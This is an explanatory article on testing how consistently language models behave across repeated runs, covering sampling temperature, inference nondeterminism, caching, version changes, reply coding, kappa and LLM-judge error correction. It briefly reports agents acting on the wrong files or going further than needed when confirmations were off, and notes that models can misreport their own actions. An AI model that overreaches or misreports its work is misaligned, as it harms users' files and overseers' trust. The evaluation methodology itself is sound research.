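Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated part of the survey on 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used only ambiguous scenarios, 302 in total. Newer and larger models were mostly decisive, and usually chose the action that followed the moral rule. On a subset of 108 scenarios, closed models such as GPT and Claude were split more evenly than 60/40 in about 6% of cases, compared with 14% for models with published weights. However, Sauter and Schirmer kept only scenarios in which exactly one of the two actions broke the rule, so the models always had an option that followed it, which may have made it easier to be decisive.

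They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. In 12 of these, between 30 and 70% of people chose the rule-breaking action. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models were that divided in at most four. The figures for people are rough, since only about 33 people would have seen the original version of any one scenario. But they suggest that many of the scenarios divide people, and that recent models often strongly favour one action in those scenarios. Some scenarios also seem less ambiguous than Scherrer and colleagues intended, because in the other eight at least 70% of people chose the same action.

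The forced choice does not seem to explain all of this confidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* asked both people and models which patient should receive a kidney, and allowed them to answer that they were undecided. The models gave that answer much less often than people did.

### Three views of what the model should do

Some would say that a model does well if it always gives the same answer to a dilemma that divides people, because users can predict what it will do. An office worker who knows that the model always deletes can make a backup first, but one who knows only that it deletes in 30% of runs has to prepare for both outcomes. Consistency also means that two employees who type the same words get the same treatment.

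Huang and colleagues show why an average can hide this kind of predictability. An agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Users can rely on the second agent once they know which tasks it can do. But a model that deletes the wrong reports every time is also predictable and treats everyone equally.

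Others would rather the model asked a clarifying question. Su and Cardie argue that a model that gives its best guess has to make hidden assumptions about what the user meant. On this view, a consistent model is one that reliably asks when the request is ambiguous and reliably acts when it is clear. The models they tested were far from this. Even those most inclined to ask did so for only about 5% of ambiguous factual questions. Guessing is more serious when the model can act. Ji and colleagues, who tested agents with confirmation prompts switched off, found that between 55.8 and 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. (Their abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs.)

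Asking has drawbacks, however. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, and people who approve nearly everything may stop reading what they approve. The user's reply may also fail to resolve the ambiguity, as when the model asks which reports to delete and the user says "the old ones, obviously". *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) treats vague, contradictory or mistaken replies as a separate kind of ambiguity. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a full clarification policy as covering whether to ask, what to ask, how to use the reply and when to stop.

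Models may also ask at the wrong times. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering the agents' questions by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the fully specified version. Even assuming that the user would have supplied everything the agent needed, answers would mainly have helped agents finish incomplete work, and most constraint violations would have remained. Agents seem to have seldom asked questions in the runs where they went on to violate a constraint.

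A third view, from research on pluralistic alignment, is that AI systems should reflect the range of reasonable opinion instead of always taking one side. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares how often models and people give each verdict on the same moral dilemmas. The proportions were close where people nearly all agreed, but differed by about 30 percentage points or more where people were evenly divided. In those divided cases, even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict. By this standard, the confident answers in Sauter and Schirmer's survey are a failure.

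A tester who uses this standard also has to decide whose opinions to match. About 86% of respondents in Sauter and Schirmer's survey had a European cultural background, and opinions might have split differently in another group.

Suppose that 70% of office workers would want the model to ask about the old reports and 30% would want it to delete them at once. Each view gives a different verdict on the same behaviour:

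| What the tester wants | Model asks in 70% of runs | Model always deletes | Model always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action each time | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A clarifying question | Fails in 30% of runs | Fails in every run | Passes, if it acts on the clear version |
| A spread that matches reasonable opinion | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The tester should choose the standard before looking at the results, because the 70% model can pass or fail on the same data depending on which standard is used. For the folder prompt, the strongest case is for asking a clarifying question, since the user knows which reports they meant and deletion may be irreversible. Matching the spread of opinion would be a poor policy here, because the 30% of runs in which the model deletes would not necessarily be for the workers who wanted deletion.

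The gambling scenario is different, since the user may have no further fact that would settle it. If the model is giving advice, it can describe both positions in every response, which would provide predictability and most of what a pluralist wants. If the model has to act, it can only freeze the account or leave it alone, and the tester has to decide whether treating similar cases alike matters more than not always favouring one side.

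## What can change between two runs of the same prompt

A tester can send the folder prompt twice, word for word, and still run two different tests. The software draws new random numbers each time, the server may do its arithmetic in a different order, and a reply may come from a cache. The model's hidden reasoning, standing instructions, tools and weights can also differ. Some of this variation is part of the behaviour the tester wants to measure, and some is an accident of the set-up. For each source, the tester has to choose whether to hold it fixed, record it or vary it on purpose.

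### Sampling

At each step, the model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which includes the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all candidates. Lowering T widens the gaps between the logits, so the leading token gains probability, and raising T does the opposite.

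Suppose only two tokens can open the response to the folder prompt. At temperature 1, the token that begins a question has probability 0.7 and the token that begins a delete command has probability 0.3. At any other temperature T above 0, the probability of a question is 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T)).

| Temperature | Model asks | Model deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
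| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. A tester who uses greedy decoding will see a question in every run and may conclude that the model always responds with one.

Greedy decoding can even pick the rarer behaviour. Suppose a model's questions can open with "Which" (probability 0.25), "Before" (0.25) or "Do" (0.20), while every deletion opens with the same command token (0.30). At temperature 1, the model's response is a question in 70% of runs. At temperature 0, it is a deletion in every run, because the command token is the most likely first token.

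Many services also apply a top-p cutoff, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. In the two-token case, a top-p of 0.6 would leave only the question, even at temperature 1, so the record should include both temperature and top-p.

The random draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the first draw from seed 42 is 0.41, which is below 0.7, the model will ask in all 100 runs that reuse that seed. Another seed might give 100 deletions. Both results look perfectly reliable, but neither shows the model's 70% rate of asking. To make the experiment repeatable by others, a tester can list different seeds and use each one once.

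### Rounding and server load

Temperature 0 or a fixed seed should make every run identical, but rounding can prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example of a number format with three significant digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Such rounding means that the order of addition can change the result, which is called non-associativity. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

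The numbers a language model computes for a prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, which are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, are not batch-invariant, because they divide up a sum differently for batches of different sizes. People often attribute varying results to the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the main cause in language models, since the same calculation on the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result every time.

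The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended just before Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. These kernels are slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the researchers improved one of the kernels.

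The 80 different texts don't represent 80 different behaviours. Queens is in New York City, so both continuations are true, and a tester who recorded only whether the model answered would have counted no variation at that point. On the folder prompt, though, one of the two closest-scoring tokens might begin a question and the other a deletion.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects in reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups that combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24,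 a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The abstract understates these results as "up to 9% variation" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. A standard deviation of 9.15 points over twelve set-ups means the best and worst accuracies were at least 17 points apart.

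On MATH500, which has more problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1.04 points, so AIME'24's small size may account for part of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, varied by 1.71 points and about 210 tokens on AIME'24, although the researchers also gave it a much lower limit on response length. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared for all four models.

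Yuan and colleagues traced the splits to near ties between possible next words. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. If "know" had begun a question and "have" a deletion, the shift would have lowered the asking rate by about three points at temperature 1, which few testers would notice. At temperature 0, the rate would have dropped from 100% to 0%.

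Testers who run a model on their own hardware can now remove much of this variation. The model-serving program SGLang has an optional deterministic mode, and vLLM, another such program, comes with a test for batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026) used that test on its own method, with a temperature of 0.6 and a fixed seed. All 32 prompts produced identical tokens whether the server processed them alone or in a batch of 32, though the test covered at most eight tokens per prompt. Exact repeats are therefore possible even with random sampling, but they need both a seed to fix the random draws and deterministic kernels with batch-invariant serving to deal with the numerical differences (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Even batch-invariant kernels can give different results on another type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026),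 so the tester should record the chip, the number format and the software version.

Testers have less control over hosted models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that at temperature 0 "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". It also reports that hosted APIs don't currently guarantee deterministic results. A likely reason is the loss of throughput. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic processing cut the throughput of a server with ten other requests by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower kernels. A tester using an API can't hold the server load constant, but can spread the runs over busy and quiet hours so that no single level of load dominates the results.

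### Whether to test at temperature 0

Testers who prefer temperature 0 want to remove sampling noise, so that one run per prompt is enough and any change in the response points to a change in the prompt or the model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) provides some support for this. It examined whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, and a single run agreed with the combined result of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

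However, the five seeds in each comparison used the same temperature as the single run, so the 98.7% figure measures how similar greedy runs are to one another, not to what users get at temperature 1. Lin argues that the most reliable setting may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Temperature 0 does not reliably make longer tasks repeatable either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran software agents through the same programming tasks ten times. The share of tasks they solved varied substantially between runs, even at temperature 0 with identical settings.

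Using many prompts does not solve the problem. *GYROval* cites Miller's argument that greedy decoding can make an average over prompts both less precise and biased. Suppose the true asking rates of a set of ambiguous prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a single token determines whether each response asks a question. With many runs per prompt at temperature 1, the tester gets close to each prompt's true rate, and the variance between prompts is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always asks a question on prompts with rates above 50% and never asks on the rest, so the variance rises to 1/4. The tester would then need three times as many prompts to estimate the average rate equally well, and repeating the same prompts would not help.

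Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always gives a prompt's more likely response, which rounds each prompt's rate to 0% or 100% before the tester averages the rates. If high rates are more common than low ones, the average is therefore also wrong. For example, if a rate's frequency is proportional to its size, so that 80% is twice as common as 40%, the true average is 2/3 but the average at temperature 0 is 3/4.

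For ambiguous prompts, the main test should therefore use the settings users will have. If the company's software runs the model at temperature 1, its staff face a 30% chance of deletion, and a tester who does only greedy runs will not discover that, however many they do. Temperature 0 is still useful in a second test for comparing two set-ups closely, such as before and after a software update. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend several sampled runs for anyone who has the resources for them, and 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who has to rely on a single greedy run.

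### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before the visible response, and providers often hide some or all of them. Each reasoning token is another random draw or, at temperature 0, another place where rounding could reverse a near tie between candidate tokens. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token response would stay the same about 90% of the time, but 5,000 tokens of reasoning would stay the same less than 1% of the time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* summarizes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which reasoning models diverged on almost every problem within roughly the first 100 tokens.

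A model can reason differently in two runs and still behave the same way. For example, it might notice in one run that nobody has mentioned a backup, and in another that some of the reports belong to colleagues, but ask a question in both. The tester should therefore compare what the model finally did, and treat differences in reasoning only as a possible explanation for differences in behaviour. If the provider supplies the reasoning or a summary of it, that text can suggest where two runs diverged. But Lin warns that the text is itself generated output and may not faithfully describe how the model reached its response.

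The tester should fix and record the amount of reasoning, where the service offers a choice, and the limit on output length. A run that reaches the limit may end before the model has asked or deleted anything, and a careless tester could count it as a cautious response. If the company will use the model in both a fast mode and a reasoning mode, the tester should report a separate rate for each.

### Caching

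A response cache stores a finished reply and sends it again when the same prompt arrives. A prompt cache stores only the intermediate calculations for text the server has already processed, so the model still generates a new reply.

Response caching would ruin a repeat test. If the first run of the folder prompt resulted in a deletion, the next 99 would return copies of that response. Lin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not resend stored replies at the time of writing, but that a research team's own software might. Lin suggests disabling such caches or adding a unique identifier to every prompt. Disabling them is better for an ambiguous prompt, because an identifier is text that users would not send and could affect the response.

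*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested how well the stated confidence of eight models matched their accuracy. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave byte-identical outputs across 40 repeats, which Oliveira reports as r = 1.00. For models whose outputs varied, the correlation was 0.929 over 120 repeats. Oliveira describes this as "code-stability" and does not claim that scores would hold if the items changed. That caution is right, because greedy decoding, a fixed seed or a stored reply would each produce a correlation of 1.00, whatever the model's response rate at temperature 1.

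If 40 long replies match exactly at temperature 1, the tester should look for a fixed seed or a cache. A model that asks a clarifying question in 70% of independent runs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of asking one in 40 runs in a row, and even then the wording would normally vary. An easy check is to request a short invented story twenty times through the same software. If all twenty stories are identical, the runs are not independent.

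Prompt caching can change a model's output, although Lin regards it as harmless because the model still generates a new response. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested 80 tool-use tasks at temperature 0, processing one request at a time so that other users' requests could not affect the result. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. With caching, Qwen2.5-7B departed from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks when its weights used 16 bits each, and in 82.5% when they were compressed to about four bits. Reusing stored calculations can change the order in which numbers are added. In an agent, one changed token can alter a command and therefore everything the agent sees afterwards.

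These results come from small models on the researchers' own servers. On a set of school mathematics problems, caching changed which problems were answered correctly, with no detectable change in average accuracy. So Lin's advice may hold for a tester who only wants an average, but not for one who wants exact repeats.

That second tester should turn the prompt cache off or restore it to the same state before each run, and then check that this worked. The researchers found that one server program's command for erasing the cache reported success without erasing it, which they noticed only from the count of cached tokens. A tester who wants to reproduce ordinary use should leave the cache on and shuffle the prompts. In one configuration with default settings, repeated runs disagreed on 20.0 to 28.7% of tasks across five random orders.

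### System prompts, tools and files

The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, may include today's date, which affects which reports count as old. Runs on 31 December and 2 January could differ for this reason alone. Tool descriptions matter too. Deleting files immediately is more reasonable if, according to the delete tool's description, they stay in a recycle bin for 30 days.

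An agent also changes the files it works on. Once the first run has deleted the eleven reports, a second run would find nothing to clean up, and the tester might record it as careful. Before every run, the tester needs to restore the folder from a saved copy, including permissions and file dates. (Some copying tools give every file today's date, which would make all the reports look new.)

Lin recommends keeping the full prompts exactly as sent, the raw outputs, the settings and the time of each run. For an agent, the record should also include the tool descriptions and everything the tools returned. The tester can then find where two runs first received different text and rule out any earlier difference as a cause. If the company uses different system prompts in different departments, the tester should run the folder prompt under each of them, because an average could hide a department where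 the model never asks.

### New weights under the same name

Providers often give a model a dated name, which refers to one version, and an alias, which can later point to a newer version. Retesting through an alias after a few months may therefore compare two different models. Lin calls an alias "not a stable replication anchor" and cites research that found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several benchmarks.

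That evidence is more than three years old. It also compares two versions that OpenAI had identified as different, so it cannot show how often providers change a hosted model without notice. A new version may not change every behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores, for example, stayed stable across two versions. The tester has to measure the folder prompt again to find out whether the old rate still holds.

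Results can also differ between two dates even when the model version stays the same. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) reports giving GPT-3 a set of personality questionnaires twice in December 2022, five days apart. A later revision did the same with six other models in June 2024. The paper states that no model received an update between its two sessions. Agreement between the sessions, corrected for chance, ranged from perfect to worse than chance. GPT-3's agreement was 1.00 on a scale of how far people present themselves as cooperative and dutiful, but −0.08 on one of the two extraversion scales. GPT-4's agreement was below zero on seven of 21 scales.

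The models are obsolete, and many of the scales had only about ten items, so the individual figures are rough. But the study shows the weakness of comparing one session with one later session. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4's weights during those five days, the researchers could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for the effect of the update.

To tell the two apart, the tester needs to know how much the results vary when the model has not changed. One way is to run two batches on the first day. If the model asks in 71% of the morning runs and 69% of the afternoon runs, and then in 40% three months later, random variation is an implausible explanation if each batch is large enough. Running a second model from stored weights, on the same hardware and software each time, also helps. If its asking rate falls too, the cause is probably the prompts, tools or scoring rather than the hosted model.

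The test itself can change between two runs. In Oliveira's study, scores on one task differed by up to 12 points between two versions recorded three days apart in April 2026. Switching to the newer version moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the four-task average. Prompts and scoring code therefore need version numbers, as models do.

For a comparison over time, the tester should use the dated name and record it with every run. Providers eventually retire old versions, so running the old and new versions side by side is worthwhile while both are available. If the company's software uses the alias, the tester should also test the alias regularly, because the alias determines which model the office workers get.

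## Sorting free-text answers into categories

To calculate a response rate from 100 runs of the folder prompt, a tester has to decide which replies count as the same behaviour, since probably no two will be identical. "Which reports do you mean?" and "Should I remove last year's files or the superseded drafts?" share hardly any words, but in both cases the model leaves the folder alone until the user answers. "I've found eleven reports from 2024" and "I've deleted eleven reports from 2024" differ by one word, but only in the second case has the model deleted the files.

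### Writing the rules before the runs

A tester who defines the categories after reading the replies can make a model look more or less consistent by merging or splitting categories. Writing the sorting rules first is safer. A few pilot runs, left out of the results, will help reveal unexpected replies.

For the folder prompt, a reply could count as "asks" if the model asks the user a question whose answer affects what it will delete, and changes nothing until the user answers. It counts as "deletes" if the model removes any file before the user answers, even if it also asks something, because the question comes too late to prevent the deletion. "Refuses" applies if the model declines the task and asks nothing that would let it continue. Replies that are empty or break off before the model has done any of these things are "unusable". Anything else, such as moving the reports to an archive,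 is "other".

A model can misreport its own actions, so the tester should check for deletions by comparing file lists from before and after the run. The table applies the rules to five invented replies.

| Reply | Files | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Which reports do you mean, last year's or the superseded drafts?" | Unchanged | Asks |
| 2. "I've found eleven reports from 2024. Should I delete them?" | Unchanged | Asks |
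| 3. "I've deleted eleven reports from 2024. Should I delete the drafts too?" | Eleven gone | Deletes |
| 4. "I can't delete files that other people may need." | Unchanged | Refuses |
| 5. "I'll start by checking the dates on the" | Unchanged | Unusable |

The four usable replies form six pairs, of which one agrees (replies 1 and 2). If the tester had recorded only whether the files survived, three pairs would agree. This coarser rule may be enough for someone who worries only about lost files, but an office worker who wants the folder tidied will notice the difference between a question and a refusal.

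Leaving out unusable replies can bias the result. Suppose the model asks in 63 of 100 runs, deletes in 27 and produces unusable output in 10. Without those ten, its asking rate is 70%. But if the model tends to reason longer before it asks, most of the ten may be replies that hit the length limit before the question appeared. The true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, and the tester should report that range along with the number of unusable replies. If the tester's own software caused the fault, the tester can reasonably repeat the run. An empty reply from the model belongs in the results, because users would get it too.

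### Four ways to sort the replies

Evaluators can avoid reading free text by making the model choose between fixed options, such as "A: ask which reports" and "B: delete them", but this changes the prompt. A model that would not have asked in free text may choose A when it is listed, and one that would have archived the reports has to choose something else.

Human coders can instead read each reply and apply the written rules. An LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's replies, can do the same using a rubric (written scoring instructions).

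The fourth method is embedding similarity. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content, and the tester treats replies with similar lists as agreeing. Replies 2 and 3 would probably have more similar lists than replies 1 and 2, although 1 and 2 are the pair that agree. The method is better for finding unexpected groups of replies in a pilot than for measuring consistency.

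| Method | What can look like inconsistency | What can look like agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forced options | The model always picks the first option, and the tester shuffles the order | The model always picks the first option, and the order is fixed |
| Human coding | Two coders read a vague rule differently | Coders discuss the replies, or share a misreading of the rule |
| LLM judge | The judge labels the same reply differently on two occasions | The judge makes the same mistake every time, such as counting any reply with a question mark as "asks" |
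| Embedding similarity | Two questions in different words | A question and a deletion in similar words |

For the folder prompt, the best combination is a program that checks the files, an LLM judge for distinctions that require reading, and human coders to review a sample of the judge's work.

### Agreement beyond chance

Sometimes the tester has only the text of the replies. "I'll clear out the 2024 reports unless you object" could then divide two coders, since it is unclear whether the model has already acted. Suppose the coders sort 100 replies into two categories:

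| | Coder B: asks | Coder B: deletes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: asks | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Coder A: deletes | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 86 replies, but they would agree on many even if each assigned labels at random in these proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so κ = (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.67. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no higher than chance.

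Weighted kappa counts a disagreement as more serious the further apart the two labels are on an ordered scale, such as ask, archive, delete. Fleiss' kappa works with any number of coders. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes a version of Fleiss' kappa for testers who allow a mixed reply to have several labels.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most replies. Suppose both coders put 90 of the 100 replies under "asks" and again disagree on 14. They now agree on 83 questions and only 3 deletions. Raw agreement is still 86%, but chance agreement has risen to 82%, so κ falls to 0.22. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an extreme example in which two raters agree on 90% of cases but κ is −0.05, because they never both assign the rarer category to the same case.

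Some statisticians treat such results as a defect of kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three raters classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but κ was 0.04. AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, gave 0.88, and Zec and colleagues recommend always using it. But one rater had found no community trials, while the others had found four and six, so the low kappa correctly reflected the raters' inability to identify the rarer kind reliably. A tester needs to know about this problem if deletions are rare and are what the company cares about. Publishing the full table alongside kappa lets readers see it. In the second folder example, when one coder chose "deletes", the other agreed only 3 times in 10, compared with 23 in 30 in the first.

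Kappa is suitable for measuring agreement between coders or judges, but not between repeated runs of a single prompt. Repeated runs are independent draws from the same probabilities, so they match as often as chance predicts. If a model asks a clarifying question in 99% of runs, two runs match about 98% of the time, but the expected kappa is about zero.

### How a judge's mistakes enter the result

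Random judging errors lower measured self-agreement most for the most consistent models. If a model asks a question in every run, and a judge mislabels 10% of its replies as deletions, independently each time, the model's measured self-agreement falls from 100% to 82%. This is the chance that the judge labels both of two runs correctly (0.9², or 0.81) or both incorrectly (0.1², or 0.01). If the same judge also mislabels 10% of deletions as questions, a model that asks in 70% of runs appears to ask in 66%, and its measured self-agreement falls only from 58% to 55%.

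When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. Suppose a model deletes something in 1% of runs. If a judge catches 90% of deletions but mislabels 5% of the other replies as deletions, the measured deletion rate will be 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

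If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real deletions that the judge catches (0.90 here), and specificity is the share of other replies that it does not label as deletions (0.95). The formula gives 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from replies that humans and the judge have labelled separately. Small errors in those estimates matter when the behaviour is rare. If the tester had estimated specificity at 0.96, the corrected rate would be about 2.2%, and at 0.94 it would be negative.

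### A judge that repeats each verdict 50 times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much the judgments of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, vary when repeated. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1 and chose A, B or a tie. Each judge also scored every answer separately, from 1 to 10, another 50 times. Yagubyan picked answers of similar quality to make the task hard. Telling whether a response asks a question or deletes something should usually be easier than choosing the better of two good answers, so the figures are a reason for caution, not an estimate of how much a judge would vary on the folder prompt.

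The flip rate, the share of trials outside the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. Flips were concentrated in a few questions. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict was a tie. Random guessing among three verdicts would give a flip rate of about 60% in 50 trials, though Yagubyan calls the 56% result worse than a 50/50 split.

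Yagubyan also treats the flip rate as the chance that a verdict would change if someone ran the judge again. That chance is higher than the flip rate, because either of the two trials could be the unusual one. Based on the published results for each question, two trials of GPT-4o-mini would disagree at least 18% of the time, compared with its flip rate of 13.3%. Some flips may come from the order of the two answers, which also varied between trials, rather than from random sampling.

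The intraclass correlation for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively, even though the judges usually chose a winner when they compared the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison exaggerates small differences in quality, but it may instead be better at detecting real ones. Single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a gap of 0.36 between two averages of 50 scores is about three standard errors. Yagubyan's test found no significant difference, but it pooled all 29 questions, so preferences for A on some could cancel preferences for B on others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the same conflict between scores and direct choices in other judges.

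Adding trials raised agreement with the most common verdict across all 50 trials, quickly at first and then more slowly. A single trial matched that verdict in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 90% took a majority vote of about 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 questions where the judges changed their verdicts most often, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were too few for 95%, although the abstract says 15 trials are needed for 95% on these questions. These figures measure only how many trials it takes to find a judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

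Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so the tester should keep the wording of those instructions constant as well as the settings.

### Checking the judge

To separate a judge's variation from the model's, the tester can save the model's replies and have the judge label them several times. Any disagreement must then come from the judge. Ayyagari (2026) did this in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, where four judges assessed stored answers from ten models ten times at temperature 0. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the question set. Ayyagari counts disagreeing pairs of runs, so these figures aren't comparable with Yagubyan's flip rates. In a pilot, about 24% of Gemini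 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because its output reached the length limit before the verdict. Ayyagari solved this by requiring structured output with a separate field for the verdict.

With two categories and independent errors that are equally likely in both directions, the tester can correct the agreement between runs. If S is the judge's agreement with itself on fixed replies, A′ is the measured agreement between runs and A is the true agreement, then:

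2A − 1 = (2A′ − 1) / (2S − 1)

The judge that mislabels 10% of replies has an S of 0.82. If the runs also appear to agree 82% of the time, the true agreement is 100%. Taking the majority of three labels for each reply would cut this judge's error rate to 2.8% and raise the apparent agreement of a perfectly consistent model to about 95%.

Running a judge repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 as a judge. But when given each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise found that a very stable judge can still have only limited agreement with human raters.

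Humans therefore need to code a sample of the replies without seeing the judge's labels. If deletions are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any, so the tester can have humans code every reply the judge labelled "deletes" and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to match the full set. For numeric scores, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of human labels needed by 32.5% by choosing a subset on which the judge agreed with other models about as much as it did overall.

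The human labels also contain errors, which distort the estimates of the judge's error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, so at least two people should label the sample independently. If they often disagree, the category rule is probably too vague, and the tester should rewrite it and have all the replies relabelled before deciding whether the judge is good enough.

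## How many times to repeat a prompt, and what to compute

Once the tester has sorted the replies, the share of runs in which the model asks a question estimates its response rate. The number of runs needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be, how rare the behaviour is, and whether the result is meant to describe one prompt or ambiguous instructions in general.

### One prompt

If the model asks with probability p, the estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of

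SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true rate. For the folder model, with p = 0.7, it is 0.145 with 10 runs and 0.046 with 100. In about one ten-run test in five, this model will ask a question in exactly five or exactly nine runs. Estimating its rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 81 runs, and to within 5 points about 323.

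The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when there are few runs or when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. If the model asks in all ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were now certain. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

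| Runs with a question | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42 to 98% | 40 to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 61 to 79% | 60 to 78% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100% | 72 to 100% |

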